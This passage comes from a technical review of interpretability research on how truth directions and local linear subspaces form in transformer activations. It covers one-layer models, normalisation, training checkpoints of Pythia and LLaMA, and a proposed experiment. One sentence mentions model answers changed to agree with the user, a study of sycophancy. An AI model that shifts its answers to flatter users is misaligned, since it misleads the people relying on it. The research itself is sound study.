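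Without normalisation, the activation at the attribute token is the sum of one part that depends only on the subject and another that depends only on the attribute. The activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" therefore have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Any weighted sum of the coordinates also has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false ones, so it cannot be above a threshold for both true pairs and below it for both false pairs.

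With normalisation, a separator exists as long as the true and false activations differ in length. Every activation at the second position contains the same unit-length position vector p. After normalisation, the component along p is 1 divided by the activation's original length. With all coefficients equal to 1, the squared length is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one, so the component is 0.71 for a true pair and 0.58 for a false one, and a threshold of 0.64 separates them. The published theorem gives a wider margin because its proof leaves out the factor of ½ from the attention average, but a separator exists with or without that factor.

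Normalisation can therefore preserve information about length. If part of the activation is the same for every input, dividing by the length makes that part smaller when the rest is larger, and a linear readout can measure its size. In this model the direction for truth is the direction of the shared part, which does not depend on any particular fact.

A model that only adds a separate term for each of two things cannot determine whether they match. This setting is special because normalisation is the only operation in the model that does more than add such terms. The theorem shows that some non-linear step is necessary to create the feature and that normalisation is sufficient, but not that normalisation is necessary, since an MLP could also detect the mismatch.

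### What three gradient steps produce

Gradient descent still has to find this value matrix. Ravfogel and colleagues analyse three gradient steps from W = 0 in a version of the model without position vectors, ignoring terms that shrink as the number of facts N grows.

The first step trains the model to predict the attribute from the subject. The activation is just e_x, and the update adds u_g(x) to W e_x, so a single step memorises all the facts.

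At the second step, the activation is e_x + u_g(x). The loss still pushes it towards u_g(x), but normalisation removes the part of this push that lies along the activation. Because e_x and u_g(x) contribute equally to the activation, what remains is proportional to u_g(x) − e_x. The step adds 0.35 times this difference to W e_x. (The published proof gives e_x a coefficient of 1 here instead of 0.35, which changes the later constants but not their signs.) The model has started to subtract the subject because that turns the activation towards the answer.

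The third step trains the model to predict the second attribute. After a true pair, the activation still contains a positive amount of u_g(x) and a negative amount of e_x from the first subject. Normalisation again removes the part of the push along the activation, which amounts to pushing against these leftover terms. The gradient applies this push to every token in the context, including the first attribute y. In a true sequence y is always g(x), so W e_y acquires −u_y and +e_g⁻¹(y), the two terms that make true pairs cancel.

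Without normalisation, the loss would act only through the unembedding. Because the gradient is an outer product, every update to W would then lie along the output vectors, so the terms that subtract and restore the subject could never form.

All the important terms in this calculation come from true sequences, and the terms from false ones vanish as N grows. Training removes leftovers from the first pair because they take up length that could otherwise go to the answer. As a side effect, the model can distinguish false pairs, whose leftovers don't cancel. The same structure should therefore form even if the training data contain no false sequences, in which case the hidden bit has zero entropy and knowing it doesn't improve prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this in the simple model.

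This bias differs from the max-margin bias in the theory of Jiang and colleagues, which appears only as the vectors grow during long training. Here the structure appears in the first few steps, but those steps are unrealistic because the step size is proportional to the number of facts and the loss covers only one position at a time. In an ordinary run with 20 facts and ρ = 0.8, small-batch gradient descent learned the terms in a similar order, with the memorised facts first, the two subtractions next, and the term that restores the subject last.

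### Training the whole network

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a network with learnable embeddings and attention weights. It still had one attention head per layer and no MLP. The main version had one layer, 256 dimensions, 512 facts and ρ = 0.99. They trained it with Adam on batches of 128 sequences, and fitted linear probes during training to test whether the probes could recover T.

Learning had two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the facts and completed more than 99 per cent of true sequences correctly. It gave the correct attribute just as high a probability on false sequences, where that prediction was usually wrong. The linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. By then the network had trained on nearly a million sequences, about 10,000 of them false. The probability it gave to the correct attribute on false sequences fell at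 roughly the same time.

The trained network works much like the simple model. At the second subject, attention roughly averages the first subject and its attribute. Along the leading principal component of the embeddings, each subject is approximately the negative of its correct attribute, so true pairs nearly cancel. A probe on this average before normalisation did no better than always guessing the more common class, but a probe after normalisation could separate the two classes.

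The next table gives Ravfogel and colleagues' final probe scores at the second subject for different widths. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true sequence above a random false one, so chance is 0.5.

| Facts to memorise | 32 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The score never exceeded 0.62 at the first attribute, the token the theorem mainly concerns. The simple model separates true from false there because its fixed attention combines x and y at that token. A network that learns its own attention does not have to combine them there, since the truth bit is useful only for predicting the second attribute. In networks with three layers, four out of five runs did compute the bit at the first attribute, then copied it to the second subject in the next layer.

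Other changes left the mechanism partly intact. When the embeddings were random and fixed during training, with many more dimensions than facts, W showed the same pattern as in the simple model. When the embeddings were trainable, part of the pattern moved into them and the runs varied more. In one such network, the embeddings already contained differences between subjects and attributes. An idealised version of that network still gives a remainder of exactly zero for a true pair and a remainder with squared length 12 for a false one.

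### Data that is always true

When ρ = 1, the theory's simple model learns the truth direction from true sequences alone, but the fully trainable network never learns it. For values below 1, a higher ρ delayed the separation but did not prevent it, even at 0.999.

Attention explains at least part of the disagreement. When every sequence is true, the first pair carries no information about the second, and its leftovers only interfere with the prediction. The simple model has to attend to the first pair, so it can only cancel the leftovers. A network with trainable attention can ignore the pair instead. Ravfogel and colleagues show that the first gradient step on the attention weights shifts attention from the first subject towards the second. Once attention has moved, the activation contains no information about whether the first pair was true.

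Their analysis does not explain why the direction still forms when a small share of the data is false. A plausible reason is that the data still provides an incentive to attend to the first pair. At ρ = 0.999, using that pair saves only 0.01 bits per sequence, but training can still favour attending to it, and the delay grows as the saving shrinks. In the trainable network, then, the direction seems to need both this incentive and the non-linearity from normalisation. The claim that gradient descent produces the direction as a by-product, without an incentive from the loss, holds only when the attention is fixed.

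### Sentences and larger models

To move closer to real language, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people were born or which languages they speak. The transformers had 2, 5 or 9 layers, each with two attention heads and an MLP. Each model learned one kind of fact from pairs of sentences that were either both true or both false. The models again memorised facts first, then developed linear separation and lower confidence on false pairs. By the end of training, the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly.

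This is stronger evidence for the truth co-occurrence hypothesis than for the role of normalisation. The training data contained the correlation by design, and the models used it. But these models also have MLPs, which could detect a mismatch without normalisation.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested two predictions in LLaMA3-8B, which learned from ordinary text. The first was that false context should make the model less likely to answer correctly. When they replaced two true sentences about the languages people speak with false ones before the question, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of 4.55. Models also tend to continue any pattern in their prompt, so this result could occur without a truth bit. The second prediction was that moving activations along the direction for truth should partly reverse this effect. They took the difference between the average activations for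 true and false sentences, multiplied it by 3 and added it at layer 11. The probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false context. The direction therefore affects the output, but the experiment does not show how the model computes it.

Saved training checkpoints of the open model Pythia-6.9B were used to look for the two phases. A fact was placed after either true or false statements, and three measurements were made. The entropy gap in the table is how much more uncertain the model is after false context than after true context.

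| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Memorisation rises faster than the other two measures, but there is no clear second phase. The probe improves while the model is still learning facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data, so different facts are in different phases at any one time.

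They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The truth signal became readable gradually over many layers, rather than at a particular normalisation step. They present the one-layer model as one possible mechanism and expect large models to have others.

### How much the one-layer model can explain

One reason for caution is that Llama models apply normalisation in a different place from the fully trainable networks. Those networks normalise the residual stream itself after adding the attention update, so a probe on the stream receives normalised activations. Llama models normalise only the copy that each layer reads and leave the stream unchanged. Yet a probe on the raw stream can separate true from false in LLaMA3-8B with more than 95 per cent accuracy. If normalisation creates the feature there, a later layer must read the normalised copy and write the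 result back into the stream. This is possible because any matrix that reads the copy can use the shared component, but nobody has shown that it happens.

No experiment has removed normalisation from a large model and then looked for the truth direction. Baroni and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium was overconfident without LayerNorm, as one would expect if normalisation helps to lower confidence. However, they measured this on general text, not after false statements.

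The one-layer model also learns only one relation between subjects and attributes, whereas a language model learns thousands. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B has truth directions of varying generality. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or ethical truth, worked well on the other four. They performed close to chance on answers that the model had changed to agree with the user, although a probe trained on all the data together worked in every case.

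A mechanism based on length should produce a general direction, because a mismatch in any relation would make the activation longer and shrink the same shared component. It is harder to see how this mechanism would produce directions that work for only one kind of truth. Yet in the experiments of Ying and colleagues, those directions steered the model best, while steering along the general direction made its answers slightly worse.

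Results on negated sentences also suggest that a truth direction may detect mismatches between a subject and its attribute. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured a truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B using pairs of sentences like "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The direction ranked true above false 98 per cent of the time on new sentences of this kind, but only 8 per cent of the time on negated ones. A mismatch detector would behave this way, because "The Sun is not a planet" is true even though its subject and attribute don't match. But a different direction, calculated from both kinds of sentence, reached 95 per cent on the negated ones, so the model represents more than whether subject and attribute match.

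The same study's results are consistent with the idea that a model must have learned a fact before it can detect a mismatch. The direction scored 0.94 on common facts that the model could complete, and 0.79 on CounterFact, where the model completed only 32 per cent correctly. Vicidomini also found, across 14 small models, that attention contributes more than the MLPs at the layer where truth is easiest to read. This resembles the one-layer model, in which attention brings the subject and attribute together.

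The least realistic assumption may be that false attributes are uniformly random. "True" in this model just means "most frequent", and a false attribute follows no pattern that the model could learn. Many real falsehoods do follow one, since people repeat the same myths. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability it divided between correct and possible wrong solutions. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the share was 49 per cent, so the model had no preference for the truth. (One other consistent rule, which corrupted only a single step, did leave a small preference.)

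Krestnikov measured which answers the models preferred, not whether they had a truth direction. Inferring T would still help a model trained on consistent falsehoods, and would help more than in the original data, because the model could then predict the false attribute exactly. But the model would have memorised two attributes for each subject, and there is no obvious reason why only the true one should cancel. The resulting feature might distinguish between two sources of text rather than between truth and error.

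## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Most of the evidence for each explanation also fits at least one of the others. For example, parallel directions could come from the softmax, word statistics, or weight updates that reuse strong directions. An experiment that separates the explanations has to change something that would affect the local subspaces differently depending on which explanation is right, and measure the subspaces well enough to detect the difference.

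### Where the causes disagree

The table shows the expected effects of five changes on N, D and F, taking each cause in turn as the main one. N is the number of distinct subspaces. For example, N is 1 if a model stores the months of eight calendars in one shared plane, and 8 if each calendar has its own perpendicular plane. D is the dimension of each subspace. F is its flatness, or how far one can move within it before later layers stop responding linearly. A dash means no change, and a question mark means no clear prediction.

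| Main cause | Replace the linear output | Remove normalisation | Swap Adam or SGD for Muon | Mix topics that never shared a text | Widen the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax and max-margin bias | N↑ near the output | – | – | N↓ | N↑ |
| Linear readout | F↓ near the output | – | – | – | – |
| Word statistics | – | – | – | N↓ | D↑, then level |
| Form of the weight updates | ? | – | N↑, D↑ | N↓ early in training | – |
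| Capacity | – | – | – | N↑ | N↑ |
| Normalisation | – | D↓, F? | – | – | – |

The dashes are also predictions, of no effect. For example, if the linear readout were the main cause, changing the optimiser should make no difference. The explanations based on word statistics and capacity predict opposite results when topics are mixed. Word statistics should favour a shared subspace, because words from different topics now have neighbours in common. Limited capacity should favour separate subspaces, because features can reuse the same directions without much interference only if they never occur together.

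The theories imply little about flatness. It is unclear even whether normalisation increases or reduces it, since normalisation bends straight lines into arcs but can also turn a difference in length into a linear feature.

### How far a linear prediction holds

Let f be the function that the later layers compute, J its Jacobian at an activation h, and v a direction of length one within the local subspace. After a step of size s along v, the error of the linear prediction is

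e(s) = |f(h + sv) − f(h) − sJv| / m,

where m is the median distance between the outputs for two unrelated texts. The flat-patch distance is the smallest s for which e(s) exceeds 0.1. J is the ordinary Jacobian, not the detached one that Golden uses.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses the same numerator for single layers and assumes that it stays below ½Ls² for some constant L. The flat-patch distance is then at least √(0.2m/L), so the distance can halve if the response curves four times as strongly.

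A long flat-patch distance may only mean that later layers ignore the direction. Suppose the output moves from 0 to 1 along the curve 1/(1 + exp(−20(α − 0.5))) as the activation moves from one text's value (α = 0) to another's (α = 1). From α = 0, the flat-patch distance is 0.39, but the linear term predicts a change of only 0.0004 over that distance. The distance from the midpoint is shorter, at 0.09, yet the predicted change is much larger, at 0.47. Researchers therefore need to report the predicted change, s|Jv|/m, alongside the distance.

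Comparing Jacobians at different activations is not enough to tell the explanations apart. Skifstad and colleagues compared them at 50 activations in each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. For arbitrary prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. But the score compares only the directions in which a layer's output changes, so two Jacobians with the same output directions can score 1 even if they are sensitive to entirely different input directions.

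*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fits a single linear map to each MLP in three small models, over all of the MLP's inputs. In GPT-2 the map explained 99.6 per cent of the output variance in the third block but 22 per cent in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function but showed a very different pattern across blocks. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and not architectural. The comparison rules out the activation function as the explanation, but the models also differ in training data and in how they combine attention with the MLP.

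### Activation plateaus and stable regions

Real activations often sit on plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the output. In *Interim research report*, Stefan Heimersheim rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small in random directions, keeping their length constant. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation by 68 per cent of its length. When he started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities changed immediately.

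Heimersheim suggests that networks in superposition need to suppress the small errors that features cause in each other. Activations left the plateau sooner when moved towards another real activation than when moved in a random direction. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result because baseline effects might explain most of it.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, giving activations A and B. They replaced A with each of 50 points on the straight line from A to B and measured how far the final activation moved. When one prompt ended in "was very" and the other in "was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped and levelled off. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a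 nearly constant rate.

The next experiment tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models, while the curves in untrained models were close to straight lines. Training therefore makes the response less linear over long distances, by dividing the space into regions. An untrained network could have a long flat-patch distance almost everywhere, so a trained network's distance means little unless it is compared with an untrained network's.

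The effect of model size is hard to explain if plateaus exist to suppress interference, because wider streams should have less of it. Extra layers may explain part of the trend, although Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers. Larger models may also store more features, which would increase interference again. Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

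Activation plateaus in GPT-2 Large also appear to come from a specific part of the network, the MLPs. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* reports that the plateaus' boundaries sharpen gradually with each layer between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs at their average along the path removed the plateaus, while doing the same to attention had little effect. The MLPs' Jacobians also grew large at the boundaries. These results come from example prompt pairs, so it is unclear how general they are.

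### Dimension, tangent share and drift

A study should estimate local dimension in two ways. The first is the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of a region's variance along its i-th principal direction. The second uses distances between neighbouring points, as TwoNN does. The two estimates should agree for a flat patch with equal variance in every direction, but not for a curve. *Less is More* finds that local dimension varies between regions, so the study should report the spread as well as the average.

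The share of an activation h's squared length that lies inside its tangent space is |Ph|²/|h|², where P projects onto that space. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional stream would hold k/d of the squared length on average, or 10 per cent for 400 dimensions out of 4,000. Only a share above this baseline would suggest that the activation aligns with its tangent space more than chance predicts.

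Drift can be measured as the overlap between the same region's subspaces at two checkpoints, using the average squared cosine applied earlier to the five independent processes. Sampling error alone can look like movement, as it did for gradient subspaces, so one should divide this overlap by the overlap between two samples from one checkpoint. Directions from different training runs can't be compared this way, because a different initialization can rotate the whole residual stream.

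Another measure tests whether a subspace reaches later layers. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) uses a matrix of limited rank to predict later activations from earlier ones, then divides the variance the matrix explains by an estimated maximum. A high ratio means the information arrives linearly, but the model may not use it.

### Controls

Variance is a poor guide to what a model uses. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) kept only the eight directions that held 95 per cent of the variance in a 768-dimensional stream, and perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) kept only the top ten directions in Pythia-1B, and accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 84 to 23 per cent. Removing the top directions instead had little effect. To test whether a model uses a local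 subspace, researchers therefore have to swap the component in that subspace between texts and check that the output changes as expected.

Each measurement also needs three controls in which it should find nothing: an untrained network, shuffled labels and random concepts. A fourth control is artificial data on a known curve, with the same covariance, noise and number of points as the real activations. If the measurements cannot distinguish this curve from a flat patch, they cannot show that the real patches are flat.

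The fitting method also affects the result. Whipp found that a linear map trained for 3,000 steps explained only 25 per cent of the variance in one GPT-2 block, while the exact least-squares solution explained 95 per cent. Training had not converged because a few activation coordinates had very large variances. Linear fits may also fail on new inputs. When *Variance Is Not Importance* replaced five blocks in sequence with linear maps, the variance explained fell from 94 to 60 per cent, because each replacement changed the inputs to the next block.

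A less obvious factor that can confound comparisons between optimisers is weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights during training. Adam with ordinary weight decay adds the shrinkage to the gradient before rescaling it, whereas the variant AdamW shrinks the weights separately. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of neural collapse with SGD and Adam but not with AdamW, based on more than 3,900 runs, mostly of small image classifiers.

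Experiments that compare optimizers need to control weight decay and momentum as well as match the training loss. The softmax errors for all classes add up to zero, so gradient descent never changes the sum of the output vectors, and weight decay shrinks that sum to zero, as full collapse requires. Adam rescales the gradients, so its updates don't preserve the sum, and weight decay applied separately from the gradient may not bring it back to zero. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues also found that a difference in momentum gave two SGD runs clearly different geometry at almost the same training loss.

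A run "with Muon" may not use Muon for every matrix. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) notes that the standard version still trains the embedding and output matrices with Adam, so a standard run cannot show what Muon would do to the output layer, where the max-margin bias should act. Using different optimisers for different matrices also makes it possible to change the optimiser in one part of the network at a time.

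### Which cells existing studies fill

The most useful alternative for the output layer is harmonic loss. It gives token i a probability proportional to dᵢ⁻ⁿ, where dᵢ is the distance from the final activation to that token's vector and n is a fixed exponent. The loss is lowest when the correct token's distance is zero, so the vectors don't have to keep growing. In small tests, *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) found that the weights levelled off with harmonic loss but kept growing with the usual loss.

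In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) replaced the Euclidean distance in harmonic loss with other distances in GPT, BERT and Qwen2-style models. They report that cosine-based versions strengthen the structure of the representations, measured partly by the share of variance in the five leading directions. This suggests that concentrated representations do not need a standard softmax output. But harmonic loss removes both the endless growth and the linear log-odds, so these experiments cannot distinguish between the explanations in the first two rows of the table.

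The normalisation column has one partial result. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* found almost the same plateaus in the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed LayerNorm, so plateaus can at least persist without normalisation.

The optimiser column has better evidence. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* compared effective ranks averaged over all 12 layers. In a GPT-2-sized model, they were 11.1 with Adam and 16.0 with Muon. In an image transformer, they were 1.9 with Adam, 3.4 with SGD and 6.9 with Muon. The weight-update explanation predicts these higher values for Muon. However, the paper did not subtract the average activation, which can dominate the result, and it compared models after equal training rather than at equal loss.

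The co-occurrence thresholds for linear factual relations come from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which tracked 25 relations over eight checkpoints of the OLMo models but did not change how often anything occurred. Adding training sentences that push selected relations over the threshold, while leaving similar ones below it, would test whether co-occurrence causes the linearity.

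Li and colleagues come closest to testing both the co-occurrence and width explanations. In OLMo and Pythia models, the effective rank of the final-layer activations fell at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again, while the loss declined almost steadily. They reproduced all three phases in a small linear model with a softmax output, but only when some tokens were more common than others and the model's representations had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. When either condition was missing, the rank rose and levelled off.

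This is evidence that word statistics and limited width act together. It also supports the weight-update explanation, because gradient descent in the small model tended to store new information along directions that were already strong. But effective rank over a whole layer does not distinguish one large subspace from many small ones. Janiak and colleagues' study is the only one of these that tracks something like F during training.

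### A design for a small transformer

The following experiment would test all six causes on data with a known structure. The vocabulary has 96 tokens, one for each combination of eight topics and twelve positions on a ring. Token numbers are assigned at random. Each text has 64 tokens and a hidden direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. At each step the position stays the same with probability 1/3 and otherwise moves one place in the text's direction, so the model has to work out the direction from earlier tokens.

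In the separate version of the data, the topic never changes within a text. In the mixed version, the topic has a ½ chance at each step of being redrawn at random from all eight, while the position on the ring continues from where it was. One ring shared by all topics is enough for near-perfect prediction in both versions, because the log-probability of the next token is a topic term plus a position term.

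Word statistics nevertheless predict different geometry. Counting neighbouring tokens gives these entries of M\*:

| Pair of tokens | Separate | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic, at most one place apart | 1.88 | 1.79 |
| Different topics, at most one place apart | −2 | 0.67 |
| Further apart | −2 | −2 |

The eigenvectors are again waves around the ring. Three pairs of waves have positive eigenvalues, in the ratio 2.73 : 2 : 1, so each topic's ring should fill six dimensions. The cosine between the same wave in two topics is the entry in the second row plus 2, divided by the entry in the first row plus 2. This gives 0 for the separate version and 2.67/3.79 = 0.70 for the mixed one. The overlap between two topics' subspaces is the square of this cosine, so it should be 0 in the separate version and 0.50 in the mixed one. In the mixed version, the part that the topics share has eigenvalues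 20 times as large as the rest. Gradient descent should learn the shared part first, so the overlap should start near 1 and then fall.

The baseline model has four layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and about 0.8 million parameters, with RMSNorm, a linear output, and Adam without weight decay. Six other settings each change one thing: an MLP output, Dynamic Tanh in place of RMSNorm from the start, SGD, Muon for every matrix, a width of 32, and a width of 512. Training all seven settings on two versions of the data, with ten random seeds for each combination, takes 140 runs.

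Each run saves a checkpoint at step 0 and at every power of two up to 65,536. The early checkpoints matter because models learn simple statistics first. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a 3-million-parameter language model, the stage of learning word pairs ended after 900 of 50,000 steps. The comparison between settings uses the first checkpoint whose loss on the second half of each text is within 0.02 of the best possible value, which is about 0.64 for separate topics and 2.17 for mixed ones. SGD may need a longer run to reach that loss.

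The main statistic is the overlap between topics' subspaces, averaged over all 28 pairs of topics. At each layer, a topic's subspace contains the directions that hold 95 per cent of the variance in its mean activations at the twelve positions, after subtracting the topic's overall average. Two random six-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of 0.05 in the baseline model. A difference between settings counts if it exceeds 0.05 and its 95 per cent confidence interval over the seeds excludes zero.

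One secondary measure is the effective rank of each ring, which should be 5.6 if the word-statistics explanation is right. The other is how far the flat patch extends from each position towards its neighbour. A useful patch should at least reach the neighbour.

| Cause | Comparison | Result that would refute it as the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax and max-margin bias | Early and late checkpoints, mixed topics | The overlap falls while the output vectors keep growing |
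| Linear readout | Linear and MLP output | All three measures stay the same in the last layer |
| Word statistics | Separate and mixed topics | The overlap is no higher for mixed topics |
| Form of the weight updates | SGD and Muon, mixed topics | The overlap is no higher with SGD |
| Capacity | Widths of 32 and 128, separate topics | The overlap does not rise in the narrow stream |
| Normalisation | RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh | All three measures stay the same |

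The predictions differ most in the narrow stream. With separate topics, eight perpendicular rings need 48 dimensions, and telling the topics apart takes seven more. Under the word-statistics theory, a model of width 32 keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so each ring gets about three dimensions and the rings don't overlap. Under the capacity explanation, the model may instead reuse directions. Each ring can then keep six dimensions, but fitting all eight rings into the 25 dimensions left after separating the topics forces an average overlap of at least 0.13.

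An overlap near 1 in both versions of the data would count against word statistics as the explanation and suggest that the model favours a factored code, as in the experiment with five independent processes. Researchers can then test whether the model uses the shared ring by swapping the ring component from a text on one topic into a text on another. If the topics share a ring, the predicted position should change to match the first text while the predicted topic stays the same. If the rings are separate, the swap should not transfer the position.

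A cause that fails this test could still matter in ordinary language, which has far more features and less regular statistics. Researchers could make a first check on the effect of width with the existing Pythia models, without new training. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* lists 154 checkpoints for each model, and the three smallest all have six layers but differ in width (128, 256 and 512).
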